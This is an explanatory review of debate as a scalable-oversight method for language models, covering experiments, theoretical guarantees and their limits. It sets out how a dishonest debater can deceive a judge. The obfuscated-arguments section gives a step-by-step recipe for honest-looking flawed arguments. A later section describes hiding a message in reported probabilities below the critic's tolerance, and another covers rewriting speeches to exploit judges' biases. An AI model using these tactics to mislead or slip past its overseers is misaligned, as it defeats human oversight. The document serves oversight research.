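# Adversary strength in LLM debate as a method of safety oversight

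## How debate works and what the critic is for

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI models on tasks whose results people cannot reliably check. One model gives an answer, an opposing model looks for flaws in it, and a judge, either a human or a less capable model, reads the exchange and gives a verdict. The debaters are usually large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. Debate is part of a wider field called scalable oversight. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes the field's central question as whether an overseer with limited resources can evaluate and steer a more capable system, even when the overseer cannot reproduce the system's reasoning.

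The problem comes from how developers train these models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or compare a model's outputs, and training pushes the model toward outputs that score well. This works as long as people can tell good outputs from bad ones. When they can't, training rewards whatever looks right to them. The problem is worse with autonomous agents. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) points out that even an expert would struggle to judge an agent's full output directly, and that many tasks are too loosely specified for an automatic check to replace the expert.

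### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) starts by ordering tasks by how hard they are for a person to supervise. For some tasks, a person can show the model what to do. For others, such as making an oddly built robot do a backflip, a person cannot demonstrate the behaviour but can recognise a good attempt. For still harder tasks, a person can do neither, because a bad answer may contain a flaw too subtle to notice. A second model could point out the flaw, but it may itself be wrong for reasons the person misses, so the first model needs a chance to reply, and the second a chance to answer that reply.

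Their proposal turns this regress into a game:

1. Two models see a question.
2. Each states an answer, and the two answers may be the same.
3. The models take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which model gave the most true and useful information.
5. Each model tries to maximise its probability of winning, and whatever one gains the other loses (a zero-sum reward).

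Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on holiday. One model proposes Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans that way, until the first model objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. Each model picks the argument that most damages the other's case, so the judge follows a single line of argument instead of weighing every consideration for and against the two places. If an answer survives, the judge has reason to think the arguments nobody made would have failed, because an able opponent would have used any that worked.

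Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Where the claim is true, honesty is the winning strategy, so training a model to win also trains it to be honest. An analogy with complexity theory supports the hope that this holds with an idealised judge and perfect play. Irving and colleagues treated whether the claim holds for real people and models as a question for experiment.

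The training method is self-play, which had already produced superhuman players of Go and chess. One model plays both sides, so its opponent improves whenever it does. Irving and colleagues wrote that the debaters need to be roughly matched in strength, because a much stronger one could tell lies that its opponent cannot refute. Self-play addresses this by using the same model on both sides, but the two roles can still differ in difficulty. The last speaker faces no reply, and finding an error in a long proof is a different task from writing the proof.

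The 2018 paper included one small test, in which the judge was an image classifier trained to recognise handwritten digits from a few randomly chosen pixels. Two players who could see the whole image took turns revealing pixels to the judge, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The judge was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 88.9% of the time with six pixels chosen by the debaters. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. The gain depended heavily on making the liar commit to a particular false digit at the start. Without that rule, accuracy with six pixels was 74.4%. The players chose their moves by searching through possible games, so both played strongly, and neither could lie about a pixel. The experiment therefore tested debate under favourable conditions, and it compared debate with random evidence, not with evidence from a single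 advocate.

### Two forms of debate, and what to compare them with

In the 2018 game, both models may argue for the same answer, so neither has to lie. Many later experiments did not allow this. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) took hard comprehension questions about science-fiction stories and assigned one debater to the correct answer and another to an incorrect one. The debaters were people, many of them from a university debating team. They could read the story, while the judge saw only their arguments and the short passages they chose to quote. Assigning sides guarantees a disagreement and makes the judge's accuracy easy to measure. But it also forces one debater to defend a wrong answer, so the experimenter learns little about what that debater would have said if free to choose.

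The other common form of debate has a proposer and a critic. The proposer writes its own answer, which can be a program, a proof or a choice between two options, and the critic examines it. Experiments differ in how much freedom they give the critic. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let the critic agree or disagree, so it acts more like a checker than an advocate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) reward the critic whenever the proposer loses. One of the prompts they tried told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but the reward stayed the same.

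Both forms differ from the "multi-agent debate" in which several models discuss a problem and then vote. That method has no separate judge to persuade and is usually meant to get a better answer from the group.

To learn what the opponent in a debate contributes, Michael and colleagues introduced a comparison without one, called consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer and responds to the judge's questions. They assigned the consultant the wrong answer half of the time, to imitate a worst case of RLHF in which the model argues well for falsehoods and the human cannot tell. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept a single chatbot's answer is in much the same position as the judge of a consultancy.

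A second baseline is the judge answering alone, and it can change the picture. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used LLM debaters on the same kind of story questions:

| Judge | Alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

A judge working alone, with two answers to choose from and no access to the story, can do little better than guess. Some of debate's gain here must come from the passages the debaters quote. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) added tasks in mathematics, logic and science where the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Debate still beat consultancy, but its advantage over a judge answering alone was small or absent. Debate can therefore beat consultancy just because consultancy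 misled the judge.

Consultancy with assigned answers is also a weak baseline because the consultant must argue for the wrong answer half of the time and the judge hears only one side. In *open consultancy*, the consultant argues for the answer it prefers. In *double consultancy*, the judge sees a case for each answer, written by advocates who never see each other's arguments. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), double consultancy closed most of the accuracy gap between ordinary consultancy and debate. Those judges apparently benefited more from hearing both cases than from rebuttal.

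A critic is there to help the judge catch wrong answers, which the open versions show most plainly. In the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, judges under open consultancy believed the consultant about equally often whether it had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. When an opponent argued the other side, judges caught far more of the wrong choices, but they also rejected somewhat more of the right ones.

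### Helping a judge and training a model

A critic can be used at two stages. At inference, when a finished model is in use, the critic's objections help a judge evaluate a particular answer. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this use on scientific and technological topics unfamiliar to most people. Human judges gave a verdict before and after reading a debate, and the study was set up so that about half of them began with a mistaken belief about the topic. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy produced no improvement. Results for LLM judges were mixed. In one setting, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that chance might explain.

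Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train models. The verdict serves as a reward that changes the model. They say that after training, the model can answer without a debate. The critic matters because of what the proposer learns from facing it during training.

In the 2026 training study by Kenton and colleagues, the proposer solves a mathematics problem, the critic writes a critique, and a weaker judge model votes eight times on whether the solution is correct. If six votes favour the proposer, its reward *r* is 0.75 and the critic's is 1 − *r*, or 0.25. The rewards add up to one instead of zero, but this does not change either player's best strategy. One model plays both roles and learns from both rewards, while the judge stays fixed.

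Debate's two uses call for different measures of success. When a person wants help with a decision, the natural measure is judge accuracy, which is how often the verdict is right. For training, the measure that matters is proposer accuracy, which is how often the proposer's own answer is right. A more accurate judge is not always better for training. Suppose a proposer is right 70% of the time and the judge accepts every answer. The judge is then 70% accurate, but the proposer learns nothing because every answer earns the same reward. If a stricter judge instead accepts 40% of sound answers and 20% of flawed ones, it is right only about half the time, but the proposer can learn from it because sound answers earn more reward on average.

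Results at inference are only indirect evidence about training. Kenton and colleagues gave the same caveat about their 2024 experiments, in which no debater learned from the judge's verdicts. A critic that helps a judge on today's answers may fail once the proposer has had thousands of attempts to learn which flaws the critic misses.

### What "strength" can mean

A critic's strength can mean its ability to find flaws, its skill at persuading the judge, or the amount of optimisation behind its arguments. One can increase without the others increasing.

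**Ability to find flaws** has two parts: the detection rate, which is the share of flawed answers the critic objects to, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound answers it objects to. Neither rate measures whether the critic names the right flaw. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models both to judge whether a summary contained a flaw and to describe the flaw. People looking for flaws found about 50% more of them with the help of the models' descriptions. But the researchers saw no clear sign that, as models grew larger, their ability to describe flaws was catching up with their ability to tell good answers from bad. A model may therefore detect that an answer is flawed without giving the judge a specific flaw to check.

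**Persuasive skill** is how often a debater wins the verdict, whichever side it argues. Khan and colleagues measured it by having two debaters argue each question twice with the sides swapped, and calling the one that won more than half of the verdicts the more persuasive. To compare many debaters at once they used Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. For debaters with ratings *E*₁ and *E*₂, the first one's expected win rate is

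1 / (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400)),

so a lead of 400 points corresponds to winning about ten times out of eleven. The measure needs no answer key, which makes it usable where nobody knows the truth. For the same reason a high rating does not show that a debater is right.

A debater can persuade a judge even when there is no flaw to point out. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had LLMs argue over who committed the crime in short detective stories. They then rewrote one side's speeches to exploit known weaknesses of human judgment, by adding length, jargon or logical fallacies, or by reordering the information. They did this equally often for the true accusation and the false one. Across 369 human judges, verdicts moved an average of 8.6 percentage points toward the rewritten side. The uncertainty is considerable (a 95% interval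 of 2.9 to 14.2 points), and no single technique had a statistically significant effect by itself. The researchers had also kept only rewrites that swayed at least one LLM judge in a preliminary screening, so the figure describes selected manipulations, not typical debate.

**The amount of optimisation** is how hard someone has pushed a debater toward winning, whether by training it for longer or by picking its most successful outputs. Best-of-N sampling, which takes less compute than training, draws N critiques and keeps the one the judge scores most favourably. The research group Arcadia Alignment used it in 2026 to set the amount of optimisation separately for the proposer and the critic, which ordinary self-play does not allow. More optimisation produces more of whatever the judge rewards. If one critique in twenty is spurious but would fool the judge, a single draw carries a 5% risk,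 while the chance of at least one such critique in ten draws is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Selection favours these critiques, so the critic becomes more likely to mislead the judge even though it has learned nothing about the answer.

A critic's incentives and the number of critics are separate from how able each critic is. Even an able critic has reason to attack sound answers if it is rewarded for getting answers rejected, and reason to let flawed answers pass if it gains nothing from objecting. Adding critics helps only to the extent that they catch flaws the first one misses.

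### What silence and objection are worth

A worked example shows how much depends on the two rates. The figures are an illustration and come from no experiment. Suppose that 30% of a proposer's answers contain a flaw, and that the critic may either object or stay silent. Write *p* for the share of flawed answers, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false-alarm rate. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance of a flaw after silence as

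*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

If 300 of 1,000 answers are flawed, the judge starts with a 30% chance that any given answer is flawed. An able critic, with a detection rate of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1, raises no objection to 30 flawed answers and 630 sound ones. An answer it doesn't object to therefore has a 30 in 660 chance of being flawed, or about 4.5%. A weak critic, with rates of 0.2 and 0.05, raises no objection to 240 flawed answers and 665 sound ones, so the chance is 240 in 905, or about 26.5%, only slightly below the original 30%.

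| Critic | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Chance of a flaw after an objection | Chance of a flaw after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Able | 0.9 | 0.1 | 79% | 4.5% |
| Weak | 0.2 | 0.05 | 63% | 26.5% |
| Always objects | 1 | 1 | 30% | (never silent) |
| Never objects | 0 | 0 | (never objects) | 30% |

The weak critic is easy to overrate if you check only its objections, because nearly two thirds of them are correct and it objects to few sound answers. It fails by letting 240 flawed answers pass without comment. The critic that always objects and the critic that never objects are both worthless as signals, because each responds the same way to every answer.

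A critic's silence is evidence only if the critic would have objected to a flaw. *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, a study of how people interpret a failure to deny something, similarly holds that a human source's silence is informative when the source would like to make a claim but is held back by the need to be accurate. A critic therefore needs a reason to object, a penalty for false objections, and enough ability to tell whether an objection would be true.

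The rates also depend on the proposer. If training teaches the proposer which flaws the able critic misses, and the detection rate drops from 0.9 to 0.5 with everything else unchanged, the chance that an answer is flawed when the critic stays silent rises from 4.5% to about 19%. A judge who still relies on the old figure will trust those answers far too much.

In many debates, the rules or the reward make the critic object every time, so the judge has to learn from what the objection says. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being flawed, and the judge upholds 80% of objections to flawed answers and 20% of objections to sound ones. An upheld objection then raises the chance of a flaw to about 63%, and a dismissed one lowers it to about 10%. These changes depend entirely on the judge's ability to tell real flaws from invented ones. If the critic's false objections succeed as often as its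 true ones, the chance of a flaw stays at 30% whatever the verdict.

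## What the mathematical guarantees assume about the critic

The idea that honesty is the winning strategy in debate rests partly on complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. Theorists have proved that several idealised forms of debate reward true answers. Each proof assumes that the critic has certain abilities, and some of these assumptions are much more realistic than others.

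### One path through a large argument

Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Without help, this judge can settle only questions in P, the class that such algorithms can solve. If a model gives it a proposed solution, it can also settle questions in NP, whose solutions may be hard to find but are easy to check.

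Adding a critic lets the judge decide even harder questions. In a debate of two statements, the proposer states *x*, the critic replies with *y*, and the judge accepts or rejects. The proposer can be sure of winning only if there is some *x* that the judge will accept whatever *y* the critic gives. In symbols this is ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*), where *q* is the question and *H* is the judge's verdict. Each extra turn adds another "there exists" or "for all" and moves the debate up one level in a hierarchy of harder problems. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal play lets the judge decide anything in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on turns.

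Irving and colleagues explain the mechanism with the problem of counting the primes below 2ⁿ. Testing one number is easy, but there are 2ⁿ of them, so the judge cannot count the primes directly. The proposer states the total and the count for the lower half, which also fixes the count for the upper half. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is also wrong. The critic names a half with a wrong count, the proposer splits it again, and they continue until only one number remains for the judge to test.

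A small case, made up for illustration, shows the whole path. There are six primes below 16, but the proposer claims seven.

| Range in dispute | Proposer's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 7 | 6 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 | 2 |
| 12 to 15 | 2 | 1 |
| 14 to 15 | 1 | 0 |
| 15 | 1 | 0 |

The judge only had to notice that 15 is divisible by 3, but the critic had to choose correctly four times. If the critic had started with the range from 0 to 7, where the proposer's count of four is right, every later claim could have been true and the proposer would have won.

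To choose correctly, the critic needs to know the true count in each range, which is the same kind of problem the judge could not solve. The theorem avoids this difficulty by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy, and they don't expect trained models to answer every question in PSPACE.

### What an imperfect critic misses

A real critic will sometimes choose the wrong branch. Suppose an argument has ten levels, exactly one branch at each level contains the flaw, and the critic picks that branch with probability *p* each time, independently of its earlier choices. One wrong choice sends the debate into a sound part of the argument, so the flaw reaches the judge with probability *p*¹⁰.

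| Chance of picking the flawed branch | Flaw surfaces after 10 levels | Flaw surfaces after 20 levels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 0.9 | 35% | 12% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 82% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 98% |

An argument with two branches per level has 1,024 leaves after ten levels and about a million after twenty. If a critic picks the right branch nine times out of ten, and each choice is independent, it misses about two thirds of the flaws in the ten-level argument and seven eighths of those in the twenty-level one. Real choices would not be independent, because a critic that understands the flaw will probably choose well at every level, while one that misunderstands it may go wrong at the first. The figures therefore illustrate how errors can compound, but they don't predict how any particular model will perform.

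A detection rate of 35% is poor for relying on a single verdict. It can still be useful in training, because in this idealised game a true answer never loses, so a proposer that lies will lose more often than one that doesn't. If the critic is close to guessing, honesty still has the higher expected reward, but the difference is too small to learn from. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) considers a critic that picks at random among *q* sub-claims in each of *d* rounds. It catches a single flaw with probability 1/*q*ᵈ, so on average training must run *q*ᵈ debates to see one in which the lie fails.

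### Flaws that neither debater can find

The critic's chance of choosing the right branch depends on both the critic and the argument, which the proposer writes. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates they ran, many on physics questions, with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew contained an error, but neither could find it. They called these *obfuscated arguments*.

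For example, suppose that *x* is the product of two very large primes. A fast test can show that *x* is not prime, but nobody knows a fast method for finding its factors on an ordinary computer. A dishonest proposer claims that *x* is prime, divides the possible factors into intervals, and says that each interval contains none. The critic can run the test and be confident that the claim is false, but it would have to factor *x* to identify an interval that contains a factor. The proposer can make this argument without knowing which interval that is either.

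Matching the debaters' strength, which Irving and colleagues hoped to achieve through self-play, does not ensure that the critic can refute the proposer's argument. The critic may need exponentially more computation to refute an argument than the proposer needs to produce it. A stronger critic could handle some of these arguments, but a proposer that has also improved can choose harder sub-problems.

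Barnes and Christiano did not think the factoring trick itself would be a serious threat. A critic could explain to the judge why nobody should expect to find a mistake in a long list of intervals, even if one were there. Their physics examples worried them more because the dishonest arguments looked like honest ones. They gave a rough recipe for making them:

1. Start with the answer you have to defend.
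2. Choose a related sub-claim that is probably true if your answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if your answer is wrong.
3. Make sure that the sub-claim would support your answer and sounds like something an honest debater would say.
4. Argue for it, and repeat.

After enough repetitions, a debater defending a wrong answer has probably collected several false assumptions without knowing which. The critic can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong, but a dishonest critic can say the same about a long argument that is sound. In the honest physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano mapped out, the judge often needed at least 99% confidence in a single small step to favour the right side, which they considered unreasonable.

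Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would find any flaw in it. The argument must be short, or robust enough that a few errors cannot overturn its conclusion. Debaters limited to polynomial time can therefore support only conclusions in MA, a much weaker guarantee than PSPACE. In MA, a prover writes out a complete proof and the judge checks it with the help of random choices. They could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, but people built those arguments deliberately, and how often such arguments would arise between trained models is still unknown.

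### Writing out every step

One remedy for the danger of unstated steps is to make the proposer state every step. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) requires an argument that a person could in principle check from beginning to end. "Doubly efficient" means that both the honest debater and the judge do a limited amount of work. If solving the problem takes *T* steps, the honest debater's time grows roughly in proportion to *T* log *T*, while the number of human judgments does not grow with *T*. The dishonest debater may have unlimited computing power.

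In the simplest version, the proposer writes down the whole computation and the critic names one step it considers wrong. The judge checks that step against the few earlier results it depends on. This form of debate relies on *cross-examination*, in which a debater can question a separate copy of its opponent that has not seen the rest of the debate. This makes it hard for the opponent to change its account as the debate goes on.

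The critic also has an easier task here than in a branching debate. It can inspect every step before committing itself, so it only has to recognise the flaw once, rather than guess the right direction ten times in a row.

Human judgments complicate matters because people disagree. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore treat each judgment as random, like asking a question of someone chosen at random from a crowd. A researcher might, for example, want a review of the studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, and one of the steps is to exclude studies with obvious methodological flaws. The debate then works as follows:

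1. The proposer states the probability that a person would answer yes at the current step. It might say that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in a particular study.
2. The debaters generate a random number together, in a way that neither can control, and use it with the stated probability to settle the step as yes or no.
3. The critic can stop the debate and dispute the probability.
4. If it does, the judge puts that one question to a sample of people. The proposer wins if their answers come close enough to its figure, and the critic wins if they don't.
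5. If the critic never stops the debate, the result of the computation stands.

An honest proposer with a true claim wins at least three fifths of the time, whatever the critic does. A proposer with a false claim wins at most two fifths of the time against an honest critic. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result widens the gap between these two win rates.

The proof also requires that the final answer not be too sensitive to individual human judgments. Formally, the computation must be *K*-Lipschitz, meaning that if the probability of each human judgment changes by at most ε, the probability of the final answer changes by less than *K*ε. Averaging over a population keeps this sensitivity low, whereas a single mistaken response reverses the result if the answer depends on whether the number of people who said yes is odd or even.

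The number of human judgments grows with *K*², and is constant only in that a longer computation does not increase it. With *K* = 1, the constants printed in the protocol require about 20 million samples to settle one dispute. Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose those constants to make the proof work, and a computer-checked version of the theorem uses different ones. The result describes how the number of judgments grows and should not be read as an estimate of how many a debate would need.

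The critic's strength matters most under Rule 5, because once training is over, Brown-Cohen and colleagues would trust the proposer's output without consulting a person, as long as the critic raises no objection. This requires a critic that can predict human judgment accurately at every step. They list as an open question whether a critic with only approximate knowledge would be enough.

Another limitation is the length of the argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a model's own reasoning can be short while the version a person could check is far too long to write. One could use the short version as a guide and explore only a few branches of the long one, but that brings back the obfuscation problem. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) instead studies doubly-efficient protocols with a single prover and no critic, for computations that consult human judgment.

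### How little the judge has to read

Cross-examination also greatly reduces how much the judge has to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines *debate query complexity* as the smallest number of bits a judge must read, from the question and the debate together, to reach the right verdict.

Suppose a circuit of *s* simple logic gates can compute the answer. The proposer writes down the output of every gate, and the critic points to one that it says is wrong. The judge reads the critic's pointer, which takes log₂ *s* bits, then the gate's stated output and its two inputs. The total is at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits, or about 33 bits for a circuit of a billion gates.

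Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that a judge can decide a problem by reading a number of bits proportional to log *n*, where *n* is the length of the input, exactly when the problem belongs to PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE plus a polynomial-length hint that may depend on the input's length but not its content. If the answer depends on every bit of the input, the judge must read at least about log₂ *n* bits under any protocol, and choosing at random what to read saves no more than a few. For an input of a million bits, they put the practical figure at around 20 bits.

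Most of the bits the judge reads come from the critic and tell the judge where to look. If the critic points to a sound gate, the judge finds nothing wrong and the proposer wins, however many other gates are false. The judge can read so little only because the critic has read everything. The theorem again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Its bound limits only the number of bits the judge reads, but a person may take an hour to judge one sentence in a contract and still be wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the logarithmic bound holds when the debaters have limited computing power or when the judge is a language model.

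### Asking the critic for probabilities

Prover-estimator debate, introduced in a 2025 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, returns to branching arguments but no longer requires the critic to locate the flaw. The proposer (the "prover") splits its claim into sub-claims. The critic (the "estimator") estimates the probability of each one and how likely they are to be true or false together. The proposer then picks the sub-claim whose estimate it thinks is most wrong, says whether that estimate is too high or too low, and splits that sub-claim in turn. In each round, the proposer earns a reward if it correctly predicts the direction of an inconsistency between the critic's earlier and later estimates. In the last round, human judgment replaces the critic's estimate.

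This weakens obfuscation. Suppose a claim depends on ten sub-claims, exactly one of which is false, and nobody can tell which one. In ordinary debate, the critic would have to pick one and would usually be wrong. Here, it can give each sub-claim a 90% chance of being true and the main claim no chance, because exactly one sub-claim is false and each is equally likely to be it. Whichever sub-claim the proposer chooses is probably true, so the critic's estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If the proposer obfuscates again in the next round, the error shrinks to about one point. The proposer therefore has almost nothing to gain from obfuscating, without the critic having to find the flaw.

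Suppose instead that all ten sub-claims are true. A dishonest critic could give the same estimates and say that one sub-claim must be false. The critic would be completely wrong about the main claim but only ten points off on each sub-claim. This is the old problem of telling an honest long argument from an obfuscated one, and the protocol handles it by rejecting both.

An honest proposer therefore needs a *stable* argument to win. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim's answer has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the main conclusion has at most a ρε chance of changing. The ten-part argument has ρ = 10, because a 10% doubt about each part can add up to certainty that the whole is false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with a claim that most studies support a drug. If two thirds of the studies are favourable, a critic must cast doubt on a quarter of the favourable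 ones to overturn the majority, so ρ = 4 however many studies there are.

Stability determines how quickly training can work. An honest proposer can secure an average reward of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ after *d* rounds, so the number of debates needed before training has a usable signal grows as ρᵈ. With ten sub-claims and three rounds, a critic choosing at random would catch a flaw once in 1,000 debates. For a stable argument with ρ = 4, the corresponding figure is about once in 64, ignoring constant factors. In a chain where every link must hold, ρ equals the number of links, so the protocol does no better than random choice.

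Many mathematical proofs have this form. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might write machine-checked proofs for the mathematical parts of an argument and reserve the protocol for questions that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence. An unstable but correct argument will lose, so the method errs on the side of rejecting good answers. A July 2026 revision of the paper corrected an error in the main theorem that came from an earlier definition of stability.

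### How strong the estimating critic must be

The guarantee's assumptions about the critic depend on whether the proposer is honest. An honest proposer with a stable argument can win against any critic, however powerful. If the proposer is dishonest, the theorem guarantees that there is a critic that can limit the proposer's reward using a bounded multiple of the proposer's computation.

That multiple grows in proportion to *q* · 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of sub-claims in each round, because the critic has to represent every combination of true and false answers. This factor is 128 for two sub-claims and about ten billion for ten. The multiple also grows with the length of the question, the depth of the debate and the precision required. "Comparable effort" is a fair description only when each claim splits into very few sub-claims.

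The theorem also assumes that the critic can use the proposer's abilities at every step of its own calculation. It therefore gives no assurance when the proposer knows something the critic cannot use.

The proof shows that a good critic exists but doesn't give a practical way to find one. It constructs the critic by starting with an uninformed one and repeatedly correcting errors the proposer could exploit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that nobody could run this procedure, because each correction requires the true answers. Developers would instead have to hope that ordinary training produces a critic about as good.

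The equilibrium behind the theorem also depends on the critic's strength. It is a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which the proposer commits to a strategy and the critic then chooses the best response to it. If both conditions on the argument hold almost always and the critic responds nearly optimally, the proposer answers correctly with probability greater than 1 − 5ε, where ε is a small error rate set in advance. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating the critic several times after each update to the proposer. A critic that lags behind lets the proposer benefit from lies that a better response would have penalized.

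Even then, the guarantee holds only on average. Rewards favour a proposer that is usually right, but any single verdict may be wrong, so the result is better suited to training than to checking one important answer. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* presents a newer protocol with worst-case guarantees and a *dominant-strategy* equilibrium. A dominant strategy is best whatever the opponent does, so a debater's reason to be honest would no longer depend on how well the other side had learned to respond.

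### What happened when researchers trained the debaters

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tested the best-response assumption in practice. They trained a proposer and an estimating critic on reading-comprehension questions about long passages, starting both from the same one-billion-parameter language model. Larger commercial models stood in for the human at the end of each debate. Following the theory, they updated the critic in every round of training and the proposer only in every fifth round.

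Neither the critic nor the proposer learned much. The critic's accuracy fluctuated around 60% with no clear upward trend, and the quality of its probabilities fluctuated throughout. The proposer's rewards stayed mostly negative, and it behaved almost the same as the original model. Versions with three and eight billion parameters showed similar problems. In one printed debate, the critic gave nearly every claim a probability close to 50%, even though it could see the passage, and the proposer's sub-claims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support.

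Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what gradient-based training can learn, and they argue that the cause goes beyond scale. Their experiment can't really separate the mismatch from the effects of scale. They list small models, limited computing power, shallow debates and noisy verdicts among its limitations, and they did not test obfuscated arguments. They also trained the critic to match the stand-in judge's answers, whereas in the theory it competes for a zero-sum reward. The proposer barely changed, so there is little sign that it learned to exploit a weak critic. The more modest conclusion is that following the recommended update schedule does not by itself produce a critic that responds well.

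Theorists have begun to study that gap. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that research on scalable oversight should focus on learning, since a winning strategy for the honest side is of little use if training never produces it.

### From a theorem to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl et al., 2025) outlines one for a model trained by debate. A theorem about honest equilibria supplies only one part of the argument. The developer also has to show that training made the model good at debate, that good play in that debate implies honesty, and that the model will stay honest once it is in use.

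The first of these depends directly on the critic. A proposer may win every debate because it is honest or because its critic is too weak to expose it, and its win rate is the same in both cases. Buhl and colleagues conclude that their overall argument "is not strong with current techniques".

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases for departing from practice in established safety-critical industries, where engineers use the safety case to reduce hazards throughout a system's life. Much of the alignment work instead aims to justify a system after its developers have built it. The criticism applies especially to debate, because a critic's detection rate can fall as the proposer continues training.

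### Accurate arguments can still steer the judge

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* shows that even if the critic meets every requirement and catches any step that is wrong enough to matter, the proposer still has some freedom to influence what else the judge believes. For example, in a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe, the proposer may also want the judge to believe that neglected maintenance caused the damage. It can win honestly on the question of safety while choosing evidence that points toward neglect.

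Holland, Zhu and Xue show that, in the doubly-efficient protocol for random human judgments, the proposer can hide a message in the probabilities it reports. The critic has to tolerate small differences in probability because both debaters work from samples. The proposer can therefore shift each probability slightly, in a direction that depends on the message. Each shift is too small to justify an objection and has little effect on who wins, but the information adds up over a long debate.

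One partial remedy is to let the critic object to a pattern as well as to a single step. The critic can challenge the proposer's average deviation over the last *N* steps, and random errors tend to cancel in an average, so the tolerance can shrink in proportion to 1/√*N*. Over 100 steps, the critic can detect a steady bias about a tenth as large as before. In the analysis of this method, a proposer with a bias above the new limit wins at most one debate in 150, while an honest proposer with a true claim still wins at least three in five. The method gives the judge more work, because it has to check a whole stretch of the argument.

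## Critics that know no more than the judge

The theorems assume a critic that can find things the judge would miss. In many early experiments, the critic had this advantage because it could quote from a text hidden from the judge. When the judge can see the whole problem and the whole answer, the critic must instead notice a flaw that the judge could see but missed.

### Early results with and without a hidden text

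In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues published two studies of debate on QuALITY, a set of hard comprehension questions about long texts. One study gave each side a single turn to argue, and the other gave each side two. Debate didn't help human judges answer the questions in either study. Michael and colleagues had more success a year later with skilled human debaters. When GPT-4 debated instead, debate had no clear advantage over consultancy.

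One possible reason is that a critic is most useful against a skilled advocate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that many of the judges' errors in the human consultancies came from consultants who obscured the relevant evidence. An opponent who has read the text can reveal that evidence. A weak consultant hides less of it, which leaves less for debate to correct, and a weak critic is also less able to expose what is hidden.

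Michael and colleagues also warned that debate may not extract everything the debaters know. On some questions, if both sides argue as well as possible, their arguments may be too complex for the judge to follow, and the debate ends in stalemate. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) addresses debate's limits directly.

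Kenton and colleagues found that, on the 2024 tasks where judges saw all the material, debate could lower accuracy if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. Carro and colleagues think this fits a pattern in which debate works best when the gap is moderate. Kenton and colleagues raised another possibility, that LLM judges are unused to judging debates because developers train them to answer questions directly.

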